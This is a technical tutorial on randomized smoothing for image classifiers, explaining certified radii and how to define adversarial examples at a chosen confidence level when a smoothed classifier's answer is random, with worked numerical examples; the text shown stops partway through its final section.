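# Adversarial examples at a chosen confidence level for randomized smoothed classifiers

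## Classifiers that vote under random noise

Randomized smoothing protects a classifier, a program that gives each input one label from a fixed list, against small, deliberately chosen changes to the input. It has the classifier label many copies of the input, each with random noise added, and returns the most common label. For an idealised classifier that uses the exact probability of every label under the noise, the method mathematically guarantees that no change within a certain distance of the input can alter the label. In practice, the classifier uses a finite sample of noisy copies, so the same input can get different labels on different runs. Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2022), in *Randomized Smoothing Under Attack*, therefore defined an adversarial example of level P_a as an altered input that changes the label with probability at least P_a.

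### Adversarial examples and distance

A classifier f gives an input x the label f(x). If f is deterministic, this label is the same on every run, and an adversarial example for x is a nearby input x′ with f(x′) ≠ f(x). The term comes from Szegedy and colleagues, who found the weakness in deep image classifiers. Biggio and colleagues had independently shown it in other learned classifiers, as *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) recounts. This tutorial calls f robust at x within a distance r if every input no further than r from x gets the same label as x. An adversarial example within r is any input in that range that gets a different label. This definition compares the two labels without establishing which is correct.

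"Nearby" here means close in Euclidean distance. A computer represents an image as a list of numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. The distance between two images is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their numbers. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) illustrates the scale with the usual 256 brightness levels, where a distance of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel by 255 levels, 100 pixels by 25 levels each, or 1,000 pixels by 8 levels each.

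Many defences against such changes have been tested only against known attacks, so a better attack may break them. A certified defence proves that no adversarial example exists within some distance of a given input. Proving this directly is impractical for large neural networks, because complete verification is NP-complete for common network types. Smoothing avoids this difficulty by using only the network's outputs.

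### The ideal classifier and the deployed one

Smoothing starts from an ordinary classifier f, called the base classifier. For each number in an input x, we independently draw a random number from a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. These random numbers make up the Gaussian noise ε. Adding ε to x gives a noisy copy x + ε, and the label f(x + ε) is one vote. Because the noise is random, votes on the same input can differ. For example, the base classifier might label nine out of ten noisy copies of a photograph "owl" and the tenth "hawk".

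The ideal smoothed classifier, written g_σ, returns the label that f is most likely to give under the noise:

g_σ(x) = the label c that maximises P[f(x + ε) = c].

Despite the method's name, the ideal classifier g_σ is deterministic, as Maho and colleagues point out. The probability that a noisy copy of the photograph gets the label "owl" is a fixed number that depends only on f, x and σ, and g_σ returns the label with the highest probability. It therefore has an ordinary decision boundary. With two labels, this is the set of inputs at which each label has probability exactly one half.

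The noise is far larger than the changes it protects against. A standard test image from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers, so noise with σ = 0.25 moves it a distance of about 97. Smoothing's guarantees mostly cover distances below 3. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the large random changes "drown out" the small adversarial one. A small change to the image barely moves the cloud of noisy copies, so the vote shares can change only a little.

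For a neural network, nobody can compute the exact probabilities that g_σ compares, so a working system estimates them by drawing n noise vectors, collecting a vote for each and returning the majority label. This deployed smoothed classifier, written g_σ,n, is random. If each vote at some input has a 55% chance of being "owl" and a 45% chance of being "hawk", the ideal classifier always returns "owl". A deployed classifier returns "hawk" about 16% of the time with 101 votes and practically never with 10,001. On the boundary, where the chances are equal, it returns each label half the time, however large n is.

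*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) describes the usual setting. The attacker may know the network, its parameters and the original input, but cannot count on knowing the noise in advance, because the system draws fresh noise for every query after the attacker has chosen the change to the input.

### The certified radius

The guarantee in general use comes from Cohen and colleagues. Earlier work had already proved that smoothing protects against small changes, but with smaller distances than the truth allows. Let p_A be the probability that one vote at the original input x gives the label g_σ(x). In the two-class form of the theorem, if p_A is above one half, the ideal smoothed classifier keeps its label for every change shorter than

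R = σ Φ⁻¹(p_A).

R is the certified radius. Φ(z) is the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below z, so Φ(0) is 0.5 and Φ(1) is about 0.84. The inverse, Φ⁻¹, converts a probability back to z. If nine votes in ten go to the original label, p_A is 0.9 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. With σ = 0.25, the radius is 0.25 × 1.28, or about 0.32.

With more than two classes the runner-up matters as well. Let p_B be the probability of the second most likely label. The multi-class form is

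R = (σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

If a single runner-up has all of the remaining probability of 0.1, this again gives 0.32. If the runner-up has only 0.05 and other labels share the rest, it gives about 0.37. Most work still uses the two-class form, which treats all the other labels as a single class. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Caillon and colleagues, 2025) notes that the two-class form certifies nothing once p_A is one half or less, whereas the multi-class form can still give a positive radius. With p_A = 0.45, p_B = 0.2 and σ = 0.25, the multi-class radius is about 0.09.

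The theorem assumes nothing about the base classifier. Its proof finds the worst classifier that fits the known vote probabilities and calculates how far the input can move before that classifier's smoothed label changes. The radius is the best possible given only these probabilities, because for any longer change, some base classifier with the same probabilities at x would lose its smoothed label. A particular network may keep its label well beyond this radius. For example, Cohen and colleagues construct a base classifier on the number line that gives one label in an interval around zero and a second label everywhere else. The interval is just narrow enough for the second label to win the vote at zero. The smoothed classifier returns the second label everywhere, but the radius that the theorem certifies at zero is itself close to zero.

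For a fixed p_A, a larger σ increases the certified distance in the formula, but heavier noise also obscures the image and lowers p_A, so a larger σ is not always better. In the ImageNet experiments of Cohen and colleagues, a classifier with σ = 0.25 labelled 67% of test images correctly, and 49% were both correct and certified out to a distance of 0.5. With σ = 1.00, only 44% were correct, but 12% were both correct and certified out to 3.0. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) treats this trade-off as a basic limit of the standard method, which uses one σ for all inputs, and has a second smoothed classifier choose σ for each input.

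A certificate concerns a prediction's stability, not its correctness. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, illustrate this with a useless classifier that favours the same label with probability 0.75 at every input. At σ = 0.25, it would have a certified radius of about 0.17 everywhere. For the same reason, an input that an attacker has already altered can have a certificate.

### Estimating the radius from votes

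Since p_A is unknown, Cohen and colleagues estimate it from votes. They use a small first sample, 100 votes in their experiments, only to guess the winning label. They then draw a fresh, much larger sample to compute a lower bound on that label's probability, and use this bound in place of p_A in the formula for R. The raw vote share would be unsafe because a lucky sample would make the radius too large.

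The usual lower bound on p_A is the Clopper–Pearson bound. If k of n votes go to the winning label, the bound is the value of p_A at which a count of k or more would have probability α. The true p_A lies below this bound with probability at most α. The certificate's failure probability is therefore α, where failure means that the random draw of the noise leads the procedure to state a radius within which the ideal classifier does not keep its label. The customary value of α is 0.001, so certifying 1,000 images could produce about one false certificate. This is not an attacker's chance of success, because a true certificate covers every change within the radius, while a false one means that some change within the radius works against the ideal classifier.

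The table shows how the number of votes affects the radius, for σ = 0.25 and α = 0.001.

| Votes n | Lower bound on p_A if 90% of votes agree | Radius if 90% agree | Radius if all agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.775 | 0.19 | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 0.867 | 0.28 | 0.62 |
| 10,000 | 0.890 | 0.31 | 0.80 |
| 100,000 | 0.897 | 0.32 | 0.95 |

When 90% of the votes agree, 10,000 votes come close to the radius of 0.32 that the exact probability would give. Large samples help more in the last column. If all n votes agree, the lower bound is α^(1/n), since that is the value of p_A at which n agreeing votes have probability α. No sample of n votes can therefore certify a radius larger than σ Φ⁻¹(α^(1/n)), even for a classifier that gives every input the same label, and this maximum grows very slowly with n. Cohen and colleagues estimate that certifying a radius of 4σ takes roughly 100,000 votes.

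Prediction is easier than certification because it only has to find the leading label, and a hundred votes are usually enough unless the vote is close. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues needed 0.15 seconds for a prediction from 100 votes and 110 seconds for a certificate from 100,000. Predictions from 100 votes were correct on 65% of test images, compared with 69% from 10,000 votes. Their procedure can also decline to answer when the vote is close. The same system may well use far fewer votes to answer users than to certify. According to Maho and colleagues, sample sizes in the literature range from 100 to 100,000.

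The multi-class radius is harder to estimate because it also requires an upper bound on the runner-up's probability, and the runner-up's identity is uncertain. A safe method bounds every class separately and divides α among them, but on ImageNet this leaves each class a thousandth of α and loosens every bound. Delattre and colleagues show by a counterexample that splitting α in half between the two leading classes does not guarantee the intended confidence level. Their method groups unlikely classes together, so α is split into fewer parts.

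The certificate describes the ideal classifier g_σ, whatever the choice of n and α. Maho and colleagues criticise smoothing as a practical defence mainly because the classifier with the guarantee does not exist in practice, and the one that users and attackers query matches it only as n goes to infinity. Certifying with a large sample makes the statement about g_σ more precise, but it does not improve a deployed classifier that then answers from 100 votes.

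### Smoothing in 2026

According to Sun and colleagues, smoothing remains the most widely used probabilistic certificate, mainly because it works with large networks of any design. But Brau and colleagues note that it requires heavy computation and that its guarantee holds only with high probability. Their tutorial favours networks built to limit how fast the output can change. This gives an exact certificate from a single pass, but only for networks built that way.

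Accuracy has improved considerably since 2019. It had been limited partly because ordinary networks classify noisy images poorly, so the base classifier had to train on noise. Many newer systems put a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images, in front of the classifier. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) refines this design and reports a certified accuracy of 74% on ImageNet at distance 0.5, compared with 49% for Cohen and colleagues. The newer figure comes from only 100 images, so it could be off by several points, but hardly by enough to close the gap.

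Computing time is the harder problem to solve. Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026), in *RRISE*, calculate that certifying 50,000 ImageNet images with 100,000 votes each takes over 1,500 hours on a graphics processor. They train a second network to predict the vote shares from the clean image in one pass, and lose at most 0.84 percentage points of certified accuracy compared with sampling. Zargarbashi and colleagues also cut certification to one pass, but their guarantee limits the average rate of false approvals over many inputs and does not cover each input separately. At distance 0.14, their one-pass certificate approves 56% of ImageNet images, compared with 70% for ordinary smoothing with 2,000 votes.

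Only one of the two shortcuts removes the randomness from the label. Park and colleagues' network outputs both the label and the radius, so the same image always gets the same label. The ImageNet system of Zargarbashi and colleagues still takes its answer from a majority of 50 sampled votes, so the label can change between queries.

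## What counts as an adversarial example when the answer is random

Under the usual definition, an altered input is adversarial if the classifier labels it differently from the original. This definition works only if the classifier always gives the same answer to the same input. A deployed smoothed classifier draws new noise for every query, so the same altered input can count as adversarial in one run but not in the next.

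### Why a yes-or-no definition fails

The problem is clearest on the decision boundary of the ideal classifier g_σ, where the deployed classifier returns each of two labels half the time, no matter how many votes it counts. If the original is an owl, "the label changed" is true on about half of the runs.

Inputs close to the boundary have a milder form of the same problem. Cohen and colleagues prove that smoothing doesn't change the labels given by a linear base classifier, which separates two labels with a flat boundary. They also show that each vote goes to the label on the input's side of the boundary with probability Φ(d/σ), where d is the distance to the boundary. With σ = 0.25 and 101 votes, both labels have more than a 1% chance of winning at every input within about 0.07 of the boundary. With 10,001 votes, that distance shrinks to about 0.007, but no number of votes reduces it to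 zero.

Attackers end up in this strip because they want the smallest change that works, which lies just across the boundary. HopSkipJump, an attack that uses only the classifier's labels, finds the boundary by binary search, and a single misleading answer can send the search to the wrong place. Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause (2021), in *PopSkipJump*, measured this effect on a classifier of handwritten digits. When they randomly changed 5% of the classifier's answers, the median size of the change that HopSkipJump needed rose from 0.006 to 0.022.

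When a classifier's answer is random, a useful definition of an adversarial example has to set a probability of label change between merely possible and certain. Gaussian noise can reach any region of the input space, so any label that the base classifier uses over some region has a chance, however small, of winning the vote at every input. If a label change on at least one possible run were enough, every input would therefore be adversarial, including the unaltered original. Requiring a change on every possible run would rule out every input, because the original label also keeps some chance everywhere. Maho and colleagues make this second point, noting that no attack on a randomized defence is 100% adversarial.

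A defender could also avoid the question by fixing the noise. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) compares ordinary smoothing with a version that adds the same noise vectors on every query. That version labels each test image always correctly or always wrongly, so the old definition applies again, but an altered image that fools it once will fool it every time.

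Audigier, Bas and colleagues (2026) write in *Research activities in Integrity*, a report from a French research project, that it remains unclear how to attack randomized models properly, and that tests therefore typically overestimate how well these defences work.

### The level-P_a definition

Let x_o be the original input and x_a the altered one. For Maho and colleagues, x_a is an adversarial example of x_o of level P_a, a number from 0 to 1, if

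P[g_σ,n(x_a) ≠ g_σ(x_o)] ≥ P_a.

The left side of the ≠ sign is the label that the deployed classifier gives to the altered input x_a, and the right side is the reference label g_σ(x_o) that the ideal classifier gives to the original. The reference label is fixed, and the left side is random only because the system draws n noise vectors for each query. The probability of label change is the long-run share of answers that would differ from the reference label if someone submitted x_a repeatedly.

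P_a is the minimum probability of label change that an altered input must reach. An input whose label changes with probability 0.84 is therefore an adversarial example at every level up to 0.84, including 0.5 and 0.8. The condition doesn't limit the distance from the original input, so a photograph of an actual hawk could meet it. In practice, attackers look for the closest input that reaches the level they want.

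For a deterministic classifier, the probability of label change is either 0 or 1, so the condition is the same as the ordinary definition at every level above 0. This agrees with *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples* (2021), which treats deterministic classifiers as a special case of randomized ones. Earlier work, such as *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (2018), adapted accuracy and error to random classifiers but did not set a required level for each input.

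An attacker who accepts a level of one half can stop on the boundary of g_σ, where the attack succeeds half the time on average. Maho and colleagues believe attackers want a higher level. The closest adversarial example is then further away, because the attacker has to move past the boundary to a point where the wrong label is more likely. They give no evidence that attackers want this, but the assumption fits some later work. Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Certifiable Black-Box Attacks with Randomized Adversarial Examples*, design attacks for which the attacker fixes the required success probability in advance, for example at 90%. The assumption is most convincing for an attacker with a single attempt. Someone who can resubmit the same image until it gets through may accept a much lower level.

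### One input at three levels

In the linear classifier example with σ = 0.25, an original photograph is 0.32 from the boundary on the owl side. One vote on it gives "owl" with probability 0.90. An attacker moves it 0.35 straight across the boundary, so it ends about 0.03 inside the hawk side. One vote on the altered photograph gives "hawk" with probability 0.55. The table shows which confidence levels the altered photograph reaches against deployed classifiers with different numbers of votes.

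| Votes n | Probability of label change | Level 0.5 | Level 0.8 | Level 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.63 | yes | no | no |
| 101 | 0.84 | yes | yes | no |
| 1,001 | 0.999 | yes | yes | yes |

The photograph, the network and the noise are the same in every row, so the level that an altered input reaches depends on n. A statement such as "this is an adversarial example of level 0.8" is therefore incomplete unless it gives n. The table also shows that extra votes make the attack more reliable once the altered input has crossed the boundary, because they make the deployed classifier agree more often with the ideal one, whose label is now wrong.

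### Originals near the boundary

Suppose "owl" receives only 51% of the votes at the original input. With 101 votes, the deployed classifier returns "hawk" on about 42% of runs on the unaltered photograph. Under the definition, the photograph is an adversarial example of itself at level 0.4, at a distance of zero.

With two labels and an odd number of votes, the unaltered image cannot be adversarial at a level above one half, because the ideal label wins more than half of the runs on it. This is another reason to require a level above one half. Maho and colleagues define adversarial examples for two labels, and the guarantee does not extend to more. If three labels have probabilities of 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33, the leading label loses roughly six runs in ten with 101 votes, so the unaltered image is adversarial at level one half and somewhat above.

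Close votes are fairly common on real photographs. The prediction procedure of Cohen and colleagues, which declines to answer when the vote is too close, declined on 12% of ImageNet test images with 100 votes, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. In tests by Zargarbashi and colleagues, ordinary smoothing with σ = 0.5 and 2,000 votes left about 21% of ImageNet images without a certificate even at radius zero. Not all of these images are close to a boundary, since one label among 1,000 can lead comfortably with less than half of the votes. Still, an evaluation needs to compare the probability of a label change at the altered input with the same probability at the original. In the worked example it rises from practically 0 to 0.84, so the attack accounts for nearly all of the final probability. A rise from 0.42 to 0.60 would be much weaker evidence of an effective attack.

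### Originals with the wrong label

Now suppose the photograph shows an owl but the ideal classifier labels it "hawk". An attacker changes the photograph slightly, and the deployed classifier returns "owl" on nine runs out of ten. This is an adversarial example of level 0.9 even though the change corrected a mistake, because the reference label is the one the ideal classifier gave the original photograph, whether or not it was correct.

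The same oddity exists for deterministic classifiers, and Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sort the possible definitions by what they compare the new label with:

- In a prediction-change definition, it is the classifier's label for the original.
- In a corrupted-instance definition, it is the true label of the original.
- In an error-region definition, it is the true label of the altered input.

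The level-P_a definition is a prediction-change definition with a probability added. *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (2018) points out that under a prediction-change definition, the old label may be wrong and the new one right. All three definitions agree if the classifier labels the original image correctly and the change is too small to alter what the image shows.

Diochnos and colleagues recommend the error-region definition for general use because only it guarantees that the classifier has made a mistake. They also show, for a simple learning problem, that the choice of definition can change the results substantially. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) uses the corrupted-instance definition instead, because true labels for altered inputs are usually unavailable and the error region therefore typically can't be measured.

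For smoothing, a change in prediction is the better criterion, because the certificate also concerns whether the label changes, not whether it is correct. If the criterion were disagreement with the true label, an unaltered photograph that the classifier mislabels would count as adversarial, even with a valid certificate. Smoothed classifiers mislabel many ImageNet photographs, so the choice often matters. A test of how often attacks cause mistakes can avoid the issue by starting only from originals that g_σ labels correctly.

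### A reference label from a deployed run

The label g_σ(x_o) is convenient in theory because it is fixed. For a neural network, however, a tester can only estimate it from votes, as *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) notes. According to *RRISE*, the standard approach takes the most frequent label in the sample as the smoothed classifier's prediction.

It may therefore seem natural to replace the reference with a run of the deployed classifier on the original. Both labels in the comparison are then random. Let w_o be the probability that a deployed run at x_o returns a label other than g_σ(x_o), and let w_a be the same probability at x_a. With two labels, independent runs at x_o and x_a disagree with probability

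w_a(1 − w_o) + (1 − w_a)w_o.

Suppose "owl" has 55% of the votes at the original and n is 101, so w_o is 0.16. Even an attack that always works (w_a = 1) produces disagreement on only 84% of comparisons, so no attack can reach level 0.9. If the original is exactly on the boundary, w_o is one half and the formula gives one half for every altered input.

Storing the label from one run and reusing it keeps the reference constant, but the stored label may be the wrong one. In the same example, it is the wrong one 16% of the time, and when it is, later runs on the unaltered photograph disagree with it 84% of the time.

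A tester can come close to the ideal reference. Someone with access to the base classifier can take a very large number of votes at x_o once and apply the prediction procedure of Cohen and colleagues, which either declines to answer or returns a label that differs from g_σ(x_o) with probability at most α. Someone who sees only deployed labels can query the original many times and take the most common answer. Neither method helps with an exact tie, because Cohen and colleagues leave g_σ undefined there. Such an original has no reference label, so the level-P_a condition has no meaning for it.

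### Targeted attacks and refusals to answer

The definition of Maho and colleagues is for untargeted attacks, in which any wrong label will do. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants a particular label t. The natural counterpart is

P[g_σ,n(x_a) = t] ≥ P_a.

The targeted condition is stricter than the untargeted one when there are more than two labels, and equivalent to it when there are two. Suppose each vote on an altered image of an owl goes to "owl" with probability 0.20, to "hawk" with 0.42 and to "eagle" with 0.38. With 101 votes, the deployed classifier returns something other than "owl" on more than 99% of runs, but it returns "hawk" on only about 67%. The image therefore reaches level 0.99 for an attacker who wants any label other than "owl", but falls short of level 0.7 for one who wants "hawk". *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* makes a similar distinction for deterministic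 classifiers, with a separate measure of risk for a chosen target label.

The definition leaves open whether a refusal to answer counts as a changed label. In the worked example with 101 votes, the attacked photograph gets 55% "hawk" votes on average. Under the rule of Cohen and colleagues with α = 0.001, the system answers only if one of the two labels gets at least 68 votes, so it returns "hawk" on about 1% of runs and declines on nearly all the rest. The photograph therefore reaches level 0.99 if refusals count as changed labels, but fails even level 0.05 if they do not.

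Cohen and colleagues warn that an attacker can force frequent refusals with a change slightly shorter than the certified radius. If refusals count as label changes, adversarial examples at a high confidence level can therefore exist inside that radius. Whether refusals should count depends on what the system does after refusing, because sending an image to a human reviewer is a smaller success for the attacker than letting it through.

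### Probabilities that share the name "confidence"

Papers on smoothing use "confidence" for several different probabilities, and a figure such as "90% confidence" can refer to any of them. The table lists their values for the worked example with 101 votes, further assuming that the attacker requires level 0.8, the defender certifies the original with α = 0.001, and the network gives "owl" a score of 0.60 on a typical noisy copy of the original.

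| Quantity | What it describes | Value |
|---|---|---|
| p_A | Chance that one vote at the original gives "owl" | 0.90 |
| Wrong-vote probability q | Chance that one vote at the attacked input does not give "owl" | 0.55 |
| Probability of label change | Chance that the majority of 101 votes at the attacked input is not "owl" | 0.84 |
| Level P_a | The probability of label change that the attacker requires | 0.80 |
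| Failure probability α | Greatest chance that sampling produces a false certificate | 0.001 |
| Network score | The network's rating of "owl" on one noisy copy | 0.60 |
| Average guarantee | Greatest rate of false approvals over many inputs | 0.05 |

The most consequential confusion is between P_a, the required probability of a wrong answer, and q, the probability that a single vote is wrong. A majority vote magnifies a small lead, so with 101 votes, q = 0.55 is enough to make the answer wrong with probability 0.84. Maho and colleagues confuse the two in their experiments, where they accept an attacked image once a share P_a of single votes is wrong. At P_a = 0.8, that requires 81 wrong votes out of 101. The attacked owl gets about 56, so it would almost never be accepted, although it meets their definition at that level.

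The failure probability α applies only to the sample of votes behind a certificate. *Double Down on Defense* (2026), which applies smoothing to programs that recognise copies of images, uses α the same way. In the worked example, the certificate around the original covers distances up to about 0.32 and the attack uses a distance of 0.35, so the attack can work even if the certificate is true.

Even when a certificate has 99.9% confidence, a deployed classifier can return the certified label on fewer than 99.9% of runs. If the attacker moves the owl by 0.30, it stays inside the certified radius and g_σ still labels it "owl". But each vote there is wrong with probability 0.47, so a deployed classifier with 101 votes returns "hawk" on about 26% of runs.

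The network's own score is different from p_A. Many networks give each label a score between 0 and 1 and return the label with the highest score. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing*, point out that ordinary smoothing discards these scores, so a vote with a score of 0.51 counts as much as one with 0.99. If "owl" gets the highest score on every noisy copy, p_A is 1, even if that score is only 0.55 each time. The paper's method averages the scores instead of counting votes, and certifies a distance within which the average stays above a chosen threshold.

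Finally, some guarantees hold only on average over inputs, such as the one for Zargarbashi and colleagues' one-pass certificate. They limit to 5% the rate of false approvals, in which the system approves an altered input whose label has changed. They also call this limit α, but it means something different from the α of an ordinary certificate. As they acknowledge, the limit assumes that the attacker has no control over which original inputs arrive. An attacker who can choose the photograph may pick one for which the approval is wrong, even though the guarantee can still hold on average.

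Attack success rates hide the same difference. Suppose one attack changes the label of 80 out of 100 photographs on every run and never changes the label of the other 20, while a second attack changes the label of each of the 100 with probability 0.8. Both have an average success rate of 80%, but at level 0.9 the first has produced 80 adversarial examples and the second has produced none.

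## Other definitions of success against a randomized classifier

Success against a randomized classifier can also be defined without a confidence level. Most of these definitions average over many inputs or compare whole distributions of answers, and two classifiers can rank in opposite orders under different definitions.

### Counting successes over many inputs

*On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* borrows its definition from cryptography, where researchers describe security as a game between an attacker and a system. The attacker receives a set of unaltered images, a distance limit and as much information about the classifier as the tester chooses to reveal. The attacker may query the classifier freely before submitting N pairs, each containing an original image and an altered version. The classifier labels each altered version once, and the attacker scores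 a point if that version is within the distance limit of the original and the label is wrong. In the targeted game, the label must also be the one the attacker named in advance. The success rate is the number of points divided by N.

Each original may appear in only one pair. Otherwise an attacker could find one altered image that works and submit it N times with a few pixels changed. The rule also limits the attacker to one scored attempt per original.

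The same N pairs always produce the same success rate against a deterministic classifier, so a tester can count the altered images that work, but against a randomized classifier the success rate is a random variable. The paper argues that it no longer makes sense to speak of a set of adversarial examples, since an image's label can vary between runs. The level-P_a definition of Maho and colleagues avoids this problem, because the images that reach a given level with a given number of votes form a fixed set.

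The spread of the success rate is also useful because it distinguishes the two attacks compared earlier, which both succeed 80% of the time on average. The attack that always works on the same 80 photographs scores 80 points in every game, while the other's score varies from game to game with a standard deviation of 4 points.

The paper calls a defence effective if it makes the attack's success rate much smaller at the same distance limit, or if the attacker needs much larger changes to keep the same success rate. This definition does not specify how to compare two random success rates. The experiments repeat each test 200 times and average the results. For handwritten digits, they also estimate each altered image's probability of success, which is always 0 or 1 without added randomness but often falls in between when randomness is added.

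Theoretical work usually keeps only the average. *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples* takes each input x with true label y, finds the change within a distance r that makes a wrong answer most likely, and averages the resulting error probabilities:

expected worst-case error = average over inputs of the largest P[answer at x′ ≠ y] with x′ within r of x.

In this definition, the attacker chooses the change before the classifier draws its random numbers. *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues, 2023) shows why the order matters. Suppose an attacker can fool either of two deterministic classifiers with a small change, but no single change fools both. Under attack, a system that always uses the same classifier is wrong every time, while one that tosses a coin for each query is wrong only half the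 time, because the attacker must choose one change before the toss. The paper extends this to an infinite family of classifiers that each have an error of 1, although a random choice among them has an error of 0.

Expected error is therefore well suited to studying whether randomness helps a defender. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) uses it to compare the best randomized classifier with the best deterministic one, and notes that the randomized one is never worse. In *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (2020), Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues prove, for their version of the game, that for any deterministic classifier, some randomized classifier does better. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, their randomized defence kept 55% accuracy under a strong attack, compared with 42% for adversarial training,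 which trains a network on attacked images.

### Measuring how far an attack shifts the answers

Another approach compares the full distribution of answers before and after the attack. Pinot, Meunier and colleagues proposed it in *Theoretical evidence for adversarial robustness through randomization* (2019) because, they wrote, no existing definition of robustness suited random classifiers. They choose a measure of distance between distributions, a limit δ on that distance and a tolerated share γ of inputs. A classifier is robust within r if changes no longer than r can shift the distribution of answers by more than δ for at most a share γ of inputs.

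The most natural measure for labels is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to any group of labels. With two labels, it is the change in the probability of "owl", so an attack that lowers that probability from 0.90 to 0.45 produces a distance of 0.45. Because total variation is hard to compute in general, Pinot and colleagues mostly work with the Rényi divergence, which is easier to calculate for common kinds of noise and gives an upper bound on the total variation.

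This definition measures the attack against the classifier's own behaviour on the original, whether or not that behaviour is correct. If the classifier mislabels an original 42% of the time and the attack leaves this figure unchanged, that original adds nothing to the distance. A change that makes the answers more reliable counts as a shift just as much as one that makes them less reliable.

A limit on the shift also limits the damage to accuracy. *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples* proves that if no change within r shifts any input's distribution by more than δ in total variation, the expected worst-case error exceeds the ordinary error by at most δ. For a classifier that returns one vote under Gaussian noise, the theorem holds with

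δ = 2Φ(r/(2σ)) − 1,

whatever the network. With σ = 0.25 and r = 0.35, δ is about 0.52, so a classifier that is wrong on 10% of unaltered images is wrong on at most 62% of attacked ones. In the paper's CIFAR-10 experiments, models with over 82% accuracy on unaltered images had a guaranteed accuracy of 45% against changes of length 0.5.

This limit doesn't apply to a majority vote. The n noisy copies of an image together form one long list of numbers, and moving every copy by r moves the whole list by √n · r. The formula then becomes 2Φ(√n · r/(2σ)) − 1, which is practically 1 for 101 votes with the same r and σ, so it gives no useful guarantee. In the earlier example, where an attacker moved the owl photograph 0.35 across a flat boundary, the probability of the wrong label rises by 0.45 for a single vote but by 0.84 for a majority of 101.

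The shift can also certify the ideal smoothed classifier, but the certified radius is smaller than that of Cohen and colleagues. *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples* shows that the most likely label stays the same if it leads the runner-up by at least 2δ. If 90% of votes go to one of two labels and σ is 0.25, this certifies a distance of about 0.26, compared with 0.32 for Cohen and colleagues. With this σ, it never certifies more than about 0.34, even if every vote agrees, whereas their radius grows without limit as p_A approaches 1.

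With the Rényi divergence and γ = 0, the same definition is mathematically equivalent to a form of differential privacy, as Pinot, Yger and colleagues (2019) point out in *A unified view on differential privacy and robustness to adversarial examples*. Differential privacy requires that a small change to a database, such as replacing one person's record, barely changes the distribution of published results. Methods for adding noise in one field can therefore be used in the other.

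In *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples*, Dimitrov, Singh and colleagues (2022) measure individual attacks instead of classifiers. They call an altered input an attack on the ideal smoothed classifier if it is within a chosen distance of the original and gets a different label. They measure the attack's strength by the certified radius around the altered input, calculated with the procedure of Cohen and colleagues. This radius shows how far anyone can move the attacked image without changing its wrong label, whereas a defender would use the same calculation to certify that an attacker can't change a right label within the radius.

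In the two-class case, the strength is σ Φ⁻¹(q), where q is the wrong-vote probability at the altered input. For the attacked owl photograph, q is 0.55 and the strength is about 0.03, which is also its distance past the boundary. The strength is useful for ranking attacks that have all crossed the boundary, which a yes-or-no test against the ideal classifier can't distinguish. It doesn't depend on how many votes the deployed classifier uses.

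Dimitrov and colleagues used it to test a method that finds large regions in which the base classifier mislabels every image. They compared the strength of the image in the middle of each region with that of images from ordinary attacks on the same networks. On handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, the middle images were on average two to six times as strong. The researchers suspect that the neighbourhood of such an image contains more adversarial examples, so more of the noisy copies get a wrong label.

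The strength concerns a single wrong label, so an effective attack can look weak. In the earlier example with three labels, "hawk" led with 42% of the votes, and the deployed classifier gave a wrong answer on more than 99% of runs. Yet the standard procedure certifies no radius in that example, because no label has more than half of the votes.

### Randomness on the attacker's side

The definition of Hong and colleagues moves the randomness from the classifier to the attack. The attacker looks for a probability distribution φ over altered inputs, such as a Gaussian centred on some image x′, and draws the input to submit from it. The attack meets the definition if

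P[f(x_adv) ≠ y] ≥ p, with x_adv drawn from φ,

where y is the correct label and p is the success probability that the attacker requires. As in the level-P_a definition, there is no limit on the distance from the original.

The formula resembles the level-P_a condition, but the probability means something different. If f is deterministic, each image drawn from φ either fools it on every run or never does, so p refers to the share of images that fool f, not to how reliably any one image does. This definition suits an attacker who wants a supply of new images without having to test each one on the target first.

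The two kinds of randomness can nevertheless give the same probability. If φ is Gaussian noise centred on x′ with the same σ as the defender's, the attacker's probability of fooling the base classifier equals the wrong-vote probability q at x′, apart from the small effect of keeping pixel values in range. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) lets the attacker choose from a set of distributions over altered inputs, and defines the loss on an example as the highest expected error under any of them. The paper also shows that a majority vote over enough random draws, fixed in advance, gives a deterministic classifier whose loss is closely related to that of the random one.

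### Average error as an average over levels

Expected worst-case error is an average of the level-based measure over levels. Take one original input x_o and a distance limit r. For each altered input x′ within r of x_o, let w(x′) be the probability that the deployed classifier's answer differs from the reference label, and let M be the largest of these probabilities.

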